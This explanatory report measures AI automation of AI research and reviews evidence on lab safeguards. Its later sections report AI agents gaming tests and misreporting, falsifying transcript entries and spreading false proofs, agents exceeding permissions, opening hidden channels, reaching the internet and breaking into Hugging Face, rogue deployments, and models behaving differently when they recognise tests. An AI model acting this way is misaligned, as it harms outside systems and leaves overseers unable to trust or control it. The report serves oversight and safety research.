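Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separated two conclusions that people were drawing from the assessment. He became much more confident that AI would soon automate all AI research, because AI was already better at it than he had realised and was improving faster. He became only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow, which depends on three links in the feedback loop:

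- **Better AI provides more research labour.** Davidson now thought this link was much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in models seemed to have produced a large increase in useful work.
- **More labour produces more total research effort, even without extra compute.** He changed his mind only slightly. Progress had doubled before a shortage of compute stopped it, which rules out the strictest limits that some economists have proposed, but a shortage could still slow research later.
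- **More research effort produces better AI.** He thought this link was somewhat stronger than he had believed, because recent progress, especially from reinforcement learning, had been easier than expected.

The second link is the least certain. Cotra estimates that software progress is 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If she is right, the ceiling on gains from extra labour can't be twofold (ρ = −1), but it could still be fourfold (ρ = −0.5), in which case Anthropic could be much closer to the maximum than its recent progress suggests. Davidson also thought progress might still depend on algorithms that work only in larger models, although he counted METR's failure to find bottlenecks as evidence against this.

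Another reason for doubt is that METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how closely performance on them tracks broader abilities. If AI keeps doing badly at open-ended work such as designing tests, the need for human judgement will increasingly limit the pace of research.

Cotra's scenario is still worth taking seriously because well-informed forecasters have recently guessed too low. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Further measurements could test the scenario by spring 2027. If the acceleration compounds as fast as Cotra's extrapolation requires, Anthropic's pace should be well above double by then. If it is still about double, the feedback loop is weaker than the extrapolation requires. The difference might not show up in public models in time, so Anthropic would have to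 publish scores for its internal models or let METR measure them again.

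## Measuring how much research AI does

A capability index can show a faster pace only after a company has trained and tested a better model. The research behind that model happens months earlier, so a company might notice a speed-up sooner by tracking how it does research. Anthropic argues that measuring how much AI is speeding up AI development requires evidence from inside companies, because public benchmarks cannot show it.

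Anthropic's own code counts suggest that such evidence can come early. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, compared the average contributor's daily code output with the 2021–24 level. It was 2.5 times as high in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. METR reported only in November that Anthropic's overall pace had roughly doubled. But nobody could have predicted the doubling from the code count alone, since a company can write far more code and progress only slightly faster.

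### What companies could track

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics, which they grouped by how a company would collect them.

| Source | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; AI compared with people and with mixed teams; whether monitoring catches an AI that has orders to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in compute needed for a fixed ability |
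| Surveys | How much staff think AI helps them; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work; real attempts by AI to subvert research |
| The organisation | The number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company divides its compute; compute's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

Compute's share of research spending is among the easiest measures to collect, because companies already track these costs for budgets and taxes. Suppose a company spends $6 billion a year on computing for research and $4 billion on staff and everything else, so compute's share is 60 per cent. If AI takes over more of the work, the company might double its spending on computing without hiring anyone, and the share would rise to 75 per cent. However, a larger training run or more expensive chips could also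 raise the share. Chan and colleagues would therefore check how the company divides its compute. Automation is the more likely explanation if most of the growth in compute comes from running models inside the company.

A company could measure how researchers spend their time by installing software that classifies what is on their screens. It might find that a researcher's time writing code had fallen from 20 hours a week to 4, while time checking AI's work had risen from 2 hours to 15. That would be strong evidence of automation and would also show how much checking people do. But the software would miss thinking done away from the computer, and it couldn't distinguish careful review from cursory review. Staff might also object to the surveillance.

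Attempts at subversion include sabotaging an experiment, planting a backdoor in the company's software and manipulating test results. For each attempt, the company would record how it was detected, how much damage the AI did or could have done, and whether the AI seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. The number of recorded attempts is hard to interpret because it could rise if models behave worse or if monitoring improves, and it could stay at zero if models hide what they do.

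### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Suppose agents produce 1,000 changes a week that need careful review, and staff review 900, leaving a gap of 100. A year later, the agents produce 5,000 such changes a week, and staff, with better tools, review 3,000. Staff now review more than three times as many changes, but the gap has grown to 2,000.

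Automation can also narrow the gap. AI keeps detailed logs of its work, can help with reviews, and may eventually make fewer mistakes than people. To find out whether the gap is growing or narrowing overall, a company could take a random sample of AI's work, record how thoroughly people reviewed each piece, and count the defects that emerge later. If the share with serious defects rises, the gap is probably growing. This metric takes more effort than most of the others, partly because researchers may disagree about what counts as a defect in an analysis or a paper.

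IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, gives some of Anthropic's figures on oversight. In August 2026 the company's agents made more than a billion decisions, and a live monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person. These figures show how much Anthropic relies on automated checks, but measuring the gap in human oversight would also require knowing how many of the other transcripts needed a person's attention.

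### Trials

A randomised trial is the most direct way to find out whether AI speeds people up. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing which tasks they did with AI and which without. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), though the developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks in 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less time (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates.

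Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made the study difficult, and some refused to join. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks because those tasks might be randomly assigned to the group without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks in that group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

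If developers withhold tasks where AI helps, a trial could greatly underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. Across all ten tasks, AI saves 25 per cent of the time. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks where AI helps, the trial will find a saving of only 8 per cent.

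*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this explanation in METR's data. The average speed-up was 6 per cent, but it was 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save them a lot of time, which are the tasks they had most reason to withhold.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also randomise people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing, but even fewer developers might accept that. None of these trials would directly show what happens inside an AI company, where researchers use models the public does not have.

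### Surveys

Surveys are cheaper, and a company can repeat them every month. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. It asked about speed and value separately, because AI makes some unimportant work very quick. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but this large gain in speed adds little value if the project barely needs a dashboard.

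The median worker reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. With one wording, the median estimate was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how badly developers had misjudged themselves in the first trial. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample was not representative.

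In a March 2026 survey at Anthropic, the median answer was that AI had raised staff output fourfold. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys estimate how long their current tasks would take without AI, including tasks they wouldn't have bothered to do without it. It recommends asking about value instead of time, and surveying managers or people who study productivity rather than the researchers.

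In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, because the model had already passed most of the company's tests of autonomous work. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

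In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised almost every part of this survey. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 per cent would have given the same answer as sixteen who put it at zero. Staff read in the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold, and a heading described the relevant abilities as ones "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

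Five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but not the people whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no, because one of the five had never directly answered the question.

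METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use had given no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate research. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it, since AI could do all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction. METR wanted future surveys to have more participants, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1 per cent. For earlier warning, it suggested tracking how fast algorithms become more efficient and how much the company spends on each part of research.

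### The share of research that AI leads

Company records avoid some of the problems with surveys because they show what people and agents did, but someone still has to interpret them. By summer 2026 Claude was writing 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Coding would have become five times as fast if people had written the remaining fifth at their old speed and the total amount of code had stayed the same. In practice, a company writes more code when writing it takes less effort, and much of the extra code may be worth little. For this reason, Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code.

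In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. Staff sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work logs, messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task. A separate copy of Claude graded the tasks on a scale from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for AI working alone. "Led" is the level just below full autonomy, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise.

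By this measure, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It did none of the work entirely alone. At least 90 per cent of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher. The jump looks dramatic partly because the scale has steps. If many tasks were already close to the boundary between collaborating and leading, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved many of them across it.

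The estimate also depends on Claude's judgement of its own work. People could check it by grading a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's grades. Even with perfect grading, the share of work Claude leads would not measure how much it speeds up researchers. If those tasks had once taken 26 per cent of researchers' time and now took none, researchers would get through their old work only about 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up could be much larger because Claude also helps with other tasks, or smaller if many of the tasks it leads are ones that nobody would have done before. A comment on Redwood Research's blog similarly calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does.

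### What eight times as much code means

Kwa tried to convert Anthropic's code count into a researcher speed-up. He assumed that before AI, researchers spent half their time on code and half on everything else, such as planning experiments and discussing results. In the simplest version of his model, research output depends on the two kinds of work in this way:

Researcher speed-up = (increase in code)^½ × (increase in other work)^½

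If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, the speed-up is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The square root reflects diminishing returns, since a researcher with more code but no more ideas gains less from each additional program.

Kwa found that the answer barely changes if code is an even poorer substitute for thinking than this formula assumes. If extra code were nearly useless without extra thinking, researchers would spend less time on code and more on thinking. To produce eight times as much code in the time left, they would need AI to make them perhaps 23 times as fast at coding, and the time this saved would still make them about 2.75 times as productive overall. This assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, which they may not do if writing code with AI is fun.

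The quality of the code matters more. AI probably helps most with low-stakes programs, such as a quick chart, and less with code that controls an expensive training run. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, and Kwa used a rough middle value of 1.83. Dividing by that value would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4 times as much useful code.

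| Assumptions | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|
| New code is as useful as old code, and AI helps only with code | 2.8 times |
| The same, but AI also increases other work by 1.3 times | 3.2 times |
| AI helps much more with low-stakes code than with high-stakes code | 2.3 to 2.7 times |
| The same, and AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.8 to 2.1 times |

Kwa's central estimate was a speed-up of about 2.5 times, though others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. The speed-up could be even lower if much of the new code has little value. For example, METR's staff have used AI to build a tool they would not have written by hand, which displays how the tasks in a project depend on one another. If half of the 4.4-fold increase were worthless, the simple formula would give a speed-up of 1.5 times.

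The effect on the overall pace of progress is smaller still. In Cotra's simple model, making researchers 2.5 times as productive makes software progress about 1.6 times as fast. If software normally supplies half of all progress, the overall pace rises by about 30 per cent. Eight times as much code is therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that the speed-up from AI was "well short of" a doubling.

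### Why doubling the pace takes far more than doubling the work

The same calculation in reverse shows how much faster researchers must work to double the overall pace. Cotra applied it to METR's November finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Most of the evidence METR considered most informative for that finding was redacted.

1. **Overall progress is twice as fast.** Cotra assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so software has to supply all of the increase.
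2. **Software progress is about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.** If software normally supplies a share s of progress, it has to speed up by 1 + 1/s. That gives 3 if the share is a half, and 2.5 if it is two-thirds.
3. **Researchers are about 4 to 9 times as fast.** This is the square of the software speed-up, on the assumption that labour and compute for experiments matter equally. Cotra widened the software range to 2 to 3 because the size of Anthropic's acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.
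4. **Researchers are about 10 times as fast by now.** Cotra raised the estimate because the easier ideas run out sooner.

The third step depends on how well extra labour can make up for scarce compute. Whitfill and Wu's equation represents this with ρ, which is higher if labour replaces compute more easily. With equal weights on labour and compute, a researcher speed-up of L speeds up software progress by a factor of (½L^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ). Cotra's square corresponds to ρ = 0. The table gives the researcher speed-up needed in each case.

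| Required speed of software progress | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 times | 4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2.5 times | 4.7 times | 6.3 times | 14 times |
| 3 times | 6.1 times | 9 times | 42 times |

The fourth step is even less certain. Suppose a company has to increase its research effort by 20 per cent each year to keep software improving at a steady pace. After six months at three times that pace, it has made 18 months' progress with only six months' growth in effort, so it needs another year's growth, or 20 per cent more effort. If all of that comes from faster researchers, they must speed up by a further 44 per cent, from 9 times to about 13. But if effort normally has to triple each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed in their model of self-improvement, the same calculation gives 81 times. Cotra acknowledged that the true figure could be substantially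 above or below ten.

Kwa used a different conversion. He thought progress would double in pace if researchers worked about 3.5 times as fast, because he gave labour slightly more weight than compute. He also equated doubled research output with doubled overall progress, which leaves out Cotra's second step. If software progress had to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress, researchers would have to be about 5 to 7 times as fast under his weights.

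In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guessed that employees would need to be about 5 times as productive to double the pace of AI progress, and noted that a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project implied about 8 times. Anthropic had estimated about 40 times, roughly ten times the gain its staff reported. Greenblatt was very sceptical of that estimate, and thought a 40-fold gain would much more than double the pace.

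Doubling the pace of progress could take a speed-up of about 40 times if labour is a poor substitute for compute, as the last column of the table shows, but later evidence makes this less likely. By autumn, Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, while METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled, mainly because of AI. If doubling the pace takes a speed-up of 40 times, the staff must have underestimated AI's help by a factor of three, and people usually overestimate it. The staff's figure is close to Cotra's 10, but this only weakly supports her estimate, because the workers METR surveyed reported much larger gains in speed than in value.

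### Tests on open-ended research

These conversions describe how much AI helps people, but they are little use for judging how close it is to working on its own. In an article on measuring research automation, Epoch AI complained that forecasters rely heavily on easily measured things, such as compute and energy, when they want to know how close AI is to doing AI research.

Epoch AI tried a more direct test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 only 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human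 method.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, had found a similar weakness. Agents given two unpublished research questions did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Epoch AI reported in *Our latest work* that in November it tried six models on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its capability index.

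Anthropic tested Claude on a smaller part of research, choosing what to do next at a difficult point in a real research session. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Matching the researcher is an imperfect goal, because the researcher may have chosen badly. But if this ability keeps improving, AI could take over much of the daily direction of research before it can invent a major new method.

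Anthropic's pace could have doubled despite these failures, because people can supply the ideas while AI carries them out much faster. The failures are evidence that AI can't yet run the whole process, but this evidence is limited. The two studies of original research covered only three problems in total, and companies may have stronger models in private.

### Early signs and easy targets

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics record automation that has already happened. Tests on research tasks can give earlier warning, because a company can run them before it uses a new model in its work.

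| Measure | When it gives a signal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Research tests | Before the company relies on the model | The model may already know the answer, or the company may choose tests that suit it |
| List of what AI may do without approval | When the company gives permission, before the agents use it | Exceptions may be common, and approval may be a formality |
| Staff surveys | As the work changes | Staff misjudge their own speed, and leading questions push the answers one way |
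| Code counts | As the work changes | Long or useless programs raise the count |
| Share of work that AI leads | As the work changes | The result depends on who defines and grades the tasks |
| Researchers' time | As the work changes | Staff may spend time on AI for other reasons |
| Randomised trials | Months later | Participants avoid working without AI |
| Compute's share of spending | After the company has spent the money | Prices and large training runs also change it |
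| Attempts at subversion | After an attempt | A company that looks less carefully finds fewer |

The amount of code produced is the easiest measure to game. A company that wants to look advanced can praise employees for producing more code, and they can use AI to generate as much as they want. The share of work that AI leads is almost as easy to game, because splitting one task into ten small ones can change the percentage without changing the research. Research spending is harder to fake because accountants and tax authorities also examine the figures, but a company still has some freedom in deciding what counts as research.

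Companies also have reasons to distort the figures. Chan and colleagues worried that a company might understate automation because it feared government intervention, or exaggerate it when raising money. They want independent organisations to collect or check some of the data, and suggest that governments receive the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

The last stage of automation could be the hardest to see in any of these measures. Suppose people still do the work that took 5 per cent of a project's original time, and AI does the rest almost instantly. By Amdahl's law, the project can go at most 20 times as fast as before. If the human part falls to 1 per cent, the limit rises to 100 times, but AI's share of the work rises only from 95 to 99 per cent. A company that watched only this share might think little had changed. It would learn more by recording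 which tasks still need people and testing each new model on them.

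## Evidence on whether the safeguards work

When AI does most of a company's research, people depend on safeguards to reveal mistakes and misconduct they no longer see for themselves. Until 2026, outsiders had little evidence of how well safeguards worked inside the companies. Since then, METR has examined the internal agents of four companies, and OpenAI has lost control of some of its own agents.

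### METR's first Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited chain of thought, and told METR how it used and monitored AI. Most earlier assessments had looked at a single model around the time of its public release, so they could miss dangers from unreleased models.

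METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. In automated research, such a group might use the company's chips for its own experiments or interfere with the training of the next model. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a priority.

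METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) gives the main reasons for thinking the danger was limited. The agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, all of which they would need to run a hidden operation.

The agents' motives also seemed narrow. When a task was hard, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete it or appear to have completed it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had acted egregiously to gain lasting power.

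The most capable models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so monitors could read their plans. For this reason, METR thought models of that time would find it very hard to defeat the monitors, even though outside testers found gaps in companies' monitoring of internal agents.

The companies could not veto METR's report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its private information. They could also redact that information. METR admitted leaving out some unflattering claims, partly because its work depends on good relations with companies. It said that it could not firmly defend these claims and that they had little bearing on its conclusions.

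METR's reassuring finding applied only to the models of early 2026, and METR expected much more robust rogue deployments to become plausible within months. The finding also depended on the company actively looking for rogue deployments, which OpenAI was slow to do four months later.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack into software. The tests had fewer safeguards than its public products, and OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. But agents found ways to communicate with each other, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the date of Hugging Face's disclosure comes from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies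 say*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity makes an internal service fail, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 8 | OpenAI has rebuilt the service and resumed testing, and agents set up a new message board |
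| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers and extend their access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, then says so publicly |

OpenAI took eight days to notice the break-in, and the victim noticed it before OpenAI did. The unauthorised messages had begun almost ten weeks before the alert. One OpenAI team had seen some of this behaviour in May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Better monitoring would therefore have been only part of the solution, because the company already had a warning that it did not pass to the people who needed it.

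Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Most of the agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to produce the answers, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring. OpenAI's version did not include the check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

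This makes the agents' narrow motives less reassuring than METR had found them. The agents apparently began by trying only to pass a test, but some then abandoned their own tasks to gather passwords and access that might help the group. An agent doing research could likewise cause serious harm by trying to get a good result, even without a long-term plan to take power.

Some agents refused to take part. Another recognised that it should not harm real systems but went ahead after a fellow agent told it to. In automated research, agents will constantly instruct one another, so a company has to make sure they never treat another agent's permission as a person's approval.

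METR and Redwood also found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. A company that uses such transcripts to check its AI research agents needs a separate record that the agents cannot change. The investigators also had over a thousand extremely long transcripts to analyse, and had to leave much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable. This problem will become more common as AI does more research.

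### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had good safeguards that it did not use in these tests. It later found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT models could reduce the frequency of attacks on infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Its monitors of written reasoning covered most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the company improved its monitoring after learning what the agents had done, which weakens this evidence.

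OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company has also tightened its test environments, clarified who can stop a run, and begun training models to stop when a task is impossible. It had earlier quarantined the model that led the attack.

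These changes address the failures directly, but how much they help depends on whether staff stop valuable runs when an alert is ambiguous. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. METR and Redwood looked closely only at July 7 to 13, so they did not examine the missed warning in May, OpenAI's response, or the agents' later break-in at OpenAI.

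One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. A more capable group of agents might hide better. But OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents within a day of starting to investigate, which fits METR's earlier finding that agents could not withstand an active investigation.

### Cheating that spreads

OpenAI's agents influenced one another, but it is hard to tell how much. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that joined may therefore have been the ones most willing to misbehave anyway.

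Cheating spread more clearly in a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs and a program checked the results. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent found a way to get false proofs accepted. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good methods found the false ones. According to tbreak, the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems by then, and they got false proofs of the other 34 accepted in 27 minutes.

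About 24 per cent of the agents objected, for instance by checking the false proofs, warning others or filing complaints. They could not stop the cheating because they lacked the tools. A company could let such agents hold back suspicious results until a person has reviewed them.

A company that tests its agents one at a time would miss this kind of spread. If it finds that 2 per cent cheat, it might expect about 20 cheats among 1,000 agents working together. But if half of the agents saw a cheat succeed, and 40 per cent of those copied it, the total would be about 210.

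The danger is greatest when a company trains its next model on work like the DeepMind agents' proofs. If it trained on the whole library, 34 of the 71 solutions would be examples of successful cheating. The new model might cheat even when working alone, and could spread cheating to other agents. Companies therefore need to check work before it enters a shared library or a training set, while a mistake still affects only one agent.

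Even one agent can learn to cheat in training. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model behind the attack, and that the training then reinforced it. If AI systems designed the tasks and scored the answers, they could reward cheating in the same way across far more training than people could inspect.

### Models that recognise tests

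Companies usually decide whether a model is safe enough to use for research by testing it. This works only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary work. Suppose a model misbehaves in one ordinary job out of 100, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will see it misbehave only once in 1,000 tests, and will underestimate its rate of misbehaviour in ordinary work by a factor of ten.

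This problem complicated an outside review of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by METR. METR broadly agreed with Anthropic that the model posed a low risk of catastrophe through sabotage, but was concerned that the model's ability to recognise tests might weaken the evidence, according to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur.

A model can behave worse when it recognises that it is being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were reasoning about how the test would score them, and some had read the paper describing the test. OpenAI found that this reasoning led many of them to continue the attack days after they had found the right answer. A test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it would be in ordinary work.

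If a model can distinguish tests from its other work, it might also pass that ability on to its successor. This could happen unintentionally if the model writes practice tests that resemble the real ones. Companies can keep some tests away from the models that help with training, and can also compare test results with what monitors detect in everyday work. That comparison depends on reliable monitors, and those that read a model's reasoning may become less reliable.

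### Using AI to speed up safety research

The automation that makes models more capable might also produce better safeguards. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried this at Anthropic by giving nine Claude agents the alignment research problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. People may one day face the same problem when they supervise AI more capable than themselves.

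The agents had to recover as much as possible of the performance gap between the weak teacher and the strong model trained on correct answers. Suppose the teacher judges 60 per cent of examples correctly, and the strong model would judge 80 per cent correctly with that training. A method that gets the strong model to 70 per cent has recovered half the gap.

Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 per cent in five more days, or 800 hours of combined work. This cost about $18,000. In the example, the researchers would have reached 64.6 per cent accuracy and the agents 79.4 per cent.

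The contest was uneven because the agents could invent new methods and check their scores as often as they liked. They also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. In one mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries.

Trying the winning method on new tasks is a fairer test of it. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it recovered 94 per cent of the gap on new mathematics tasks and 47 per cent on coding, which was still double the human result. Another of the agents' best methods helped with mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried one of the methods on its publicly released model Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The company thinks a better trial might have shown a larger improvement,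 since this one tested only one idea with a simple scoring method.

The result may also not carry over to other alignment problems, because the agents had a score to aim for. Anthropic chose the problem for this reason and acknowledged that most alignment problems are much less tidy. The researchers could calculate a score because they already had the correct answers. Nobody will have the correct answer when the question is whether a model much more capable than people is hiding its aims. An agent working on that question could produce convincing arguments much faster than anyone could find their mistakes, and checking results would then be the main limit on safety research.

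### A broader trial of automated safety research

In a later study, Anthropic asked Claude to correct ten kinds of fault in other models, including deception, flattery and privacy violations. Public benchmarks measured each fault, and Anthropic rejected any method that noticeably damaged a model's other abilities. Claude closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. Its best methods also worked on tests it had not seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

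On deception, Claude closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, compared with 20 per cent for methods proposed by six experienced researchers. This comparison exaggerates Claude's advantage, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not test and improve their ideas, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Claude's best method performed only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

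In the most relevant trial for automated research, a weaker model was used to correct a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. A company might therefore be able to use a model it has studied for some time to help align a more capable successor.

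However, Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training in which OpenAI's agents learned to cheat. The faults Claude corrected were also ones that people already knew how to measure. A rare fault, or one that first appears in a more capable model, may have no benchmark.

Monitors found attempted cheating in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4 per cent. Anthropic thinks it probably caught most of the cheating, because such attempts still tend to show up in the model's reasoning. But the monitor was also Claude, so it might have missed faults it shared with the model it was monitoring.

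Together, the studies are good evidence that AI can already speed up work on known, measurable faults. They are much weaker evidence that safety research will keep pace with research into more capable AI, which more often has clear scores to improve. Faster agents in both fields could therefore leave safety research further behind, unless companies put more people and computing power into the safety problems that are hard to score.

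### A dropped check on computing power

Outsiders cannot yet tell whether companies are doing this. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 per cent of its research computing power, but the estimate covers only July 13 to 20, 2026. EconoTimes reported that AI-led research and development took about 12 per cent in the same week. The two figures may overlap, since AI can lead safety research too.

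In September, Anthropic said it planned to have independent evaluators monitor measures such as how it divides its computing power. But according to Bot Mutiny, the company dropped a planned check of this allocation midway through METR's assessment that autumn.

The 6 per cent figure depends on which projects Anthropic counts as safety research. Nobody outside the company has verified that choice, though this isn't evidence that the figure is wrong.

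### Security against theft by states

There is less evidence on model theft than on agents' behaviour. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered what a company's own agents might do, and did not test whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the models. A lack of known thefts is not very reassuring, because a skilled thief could copy a model without leaving obvious signs.

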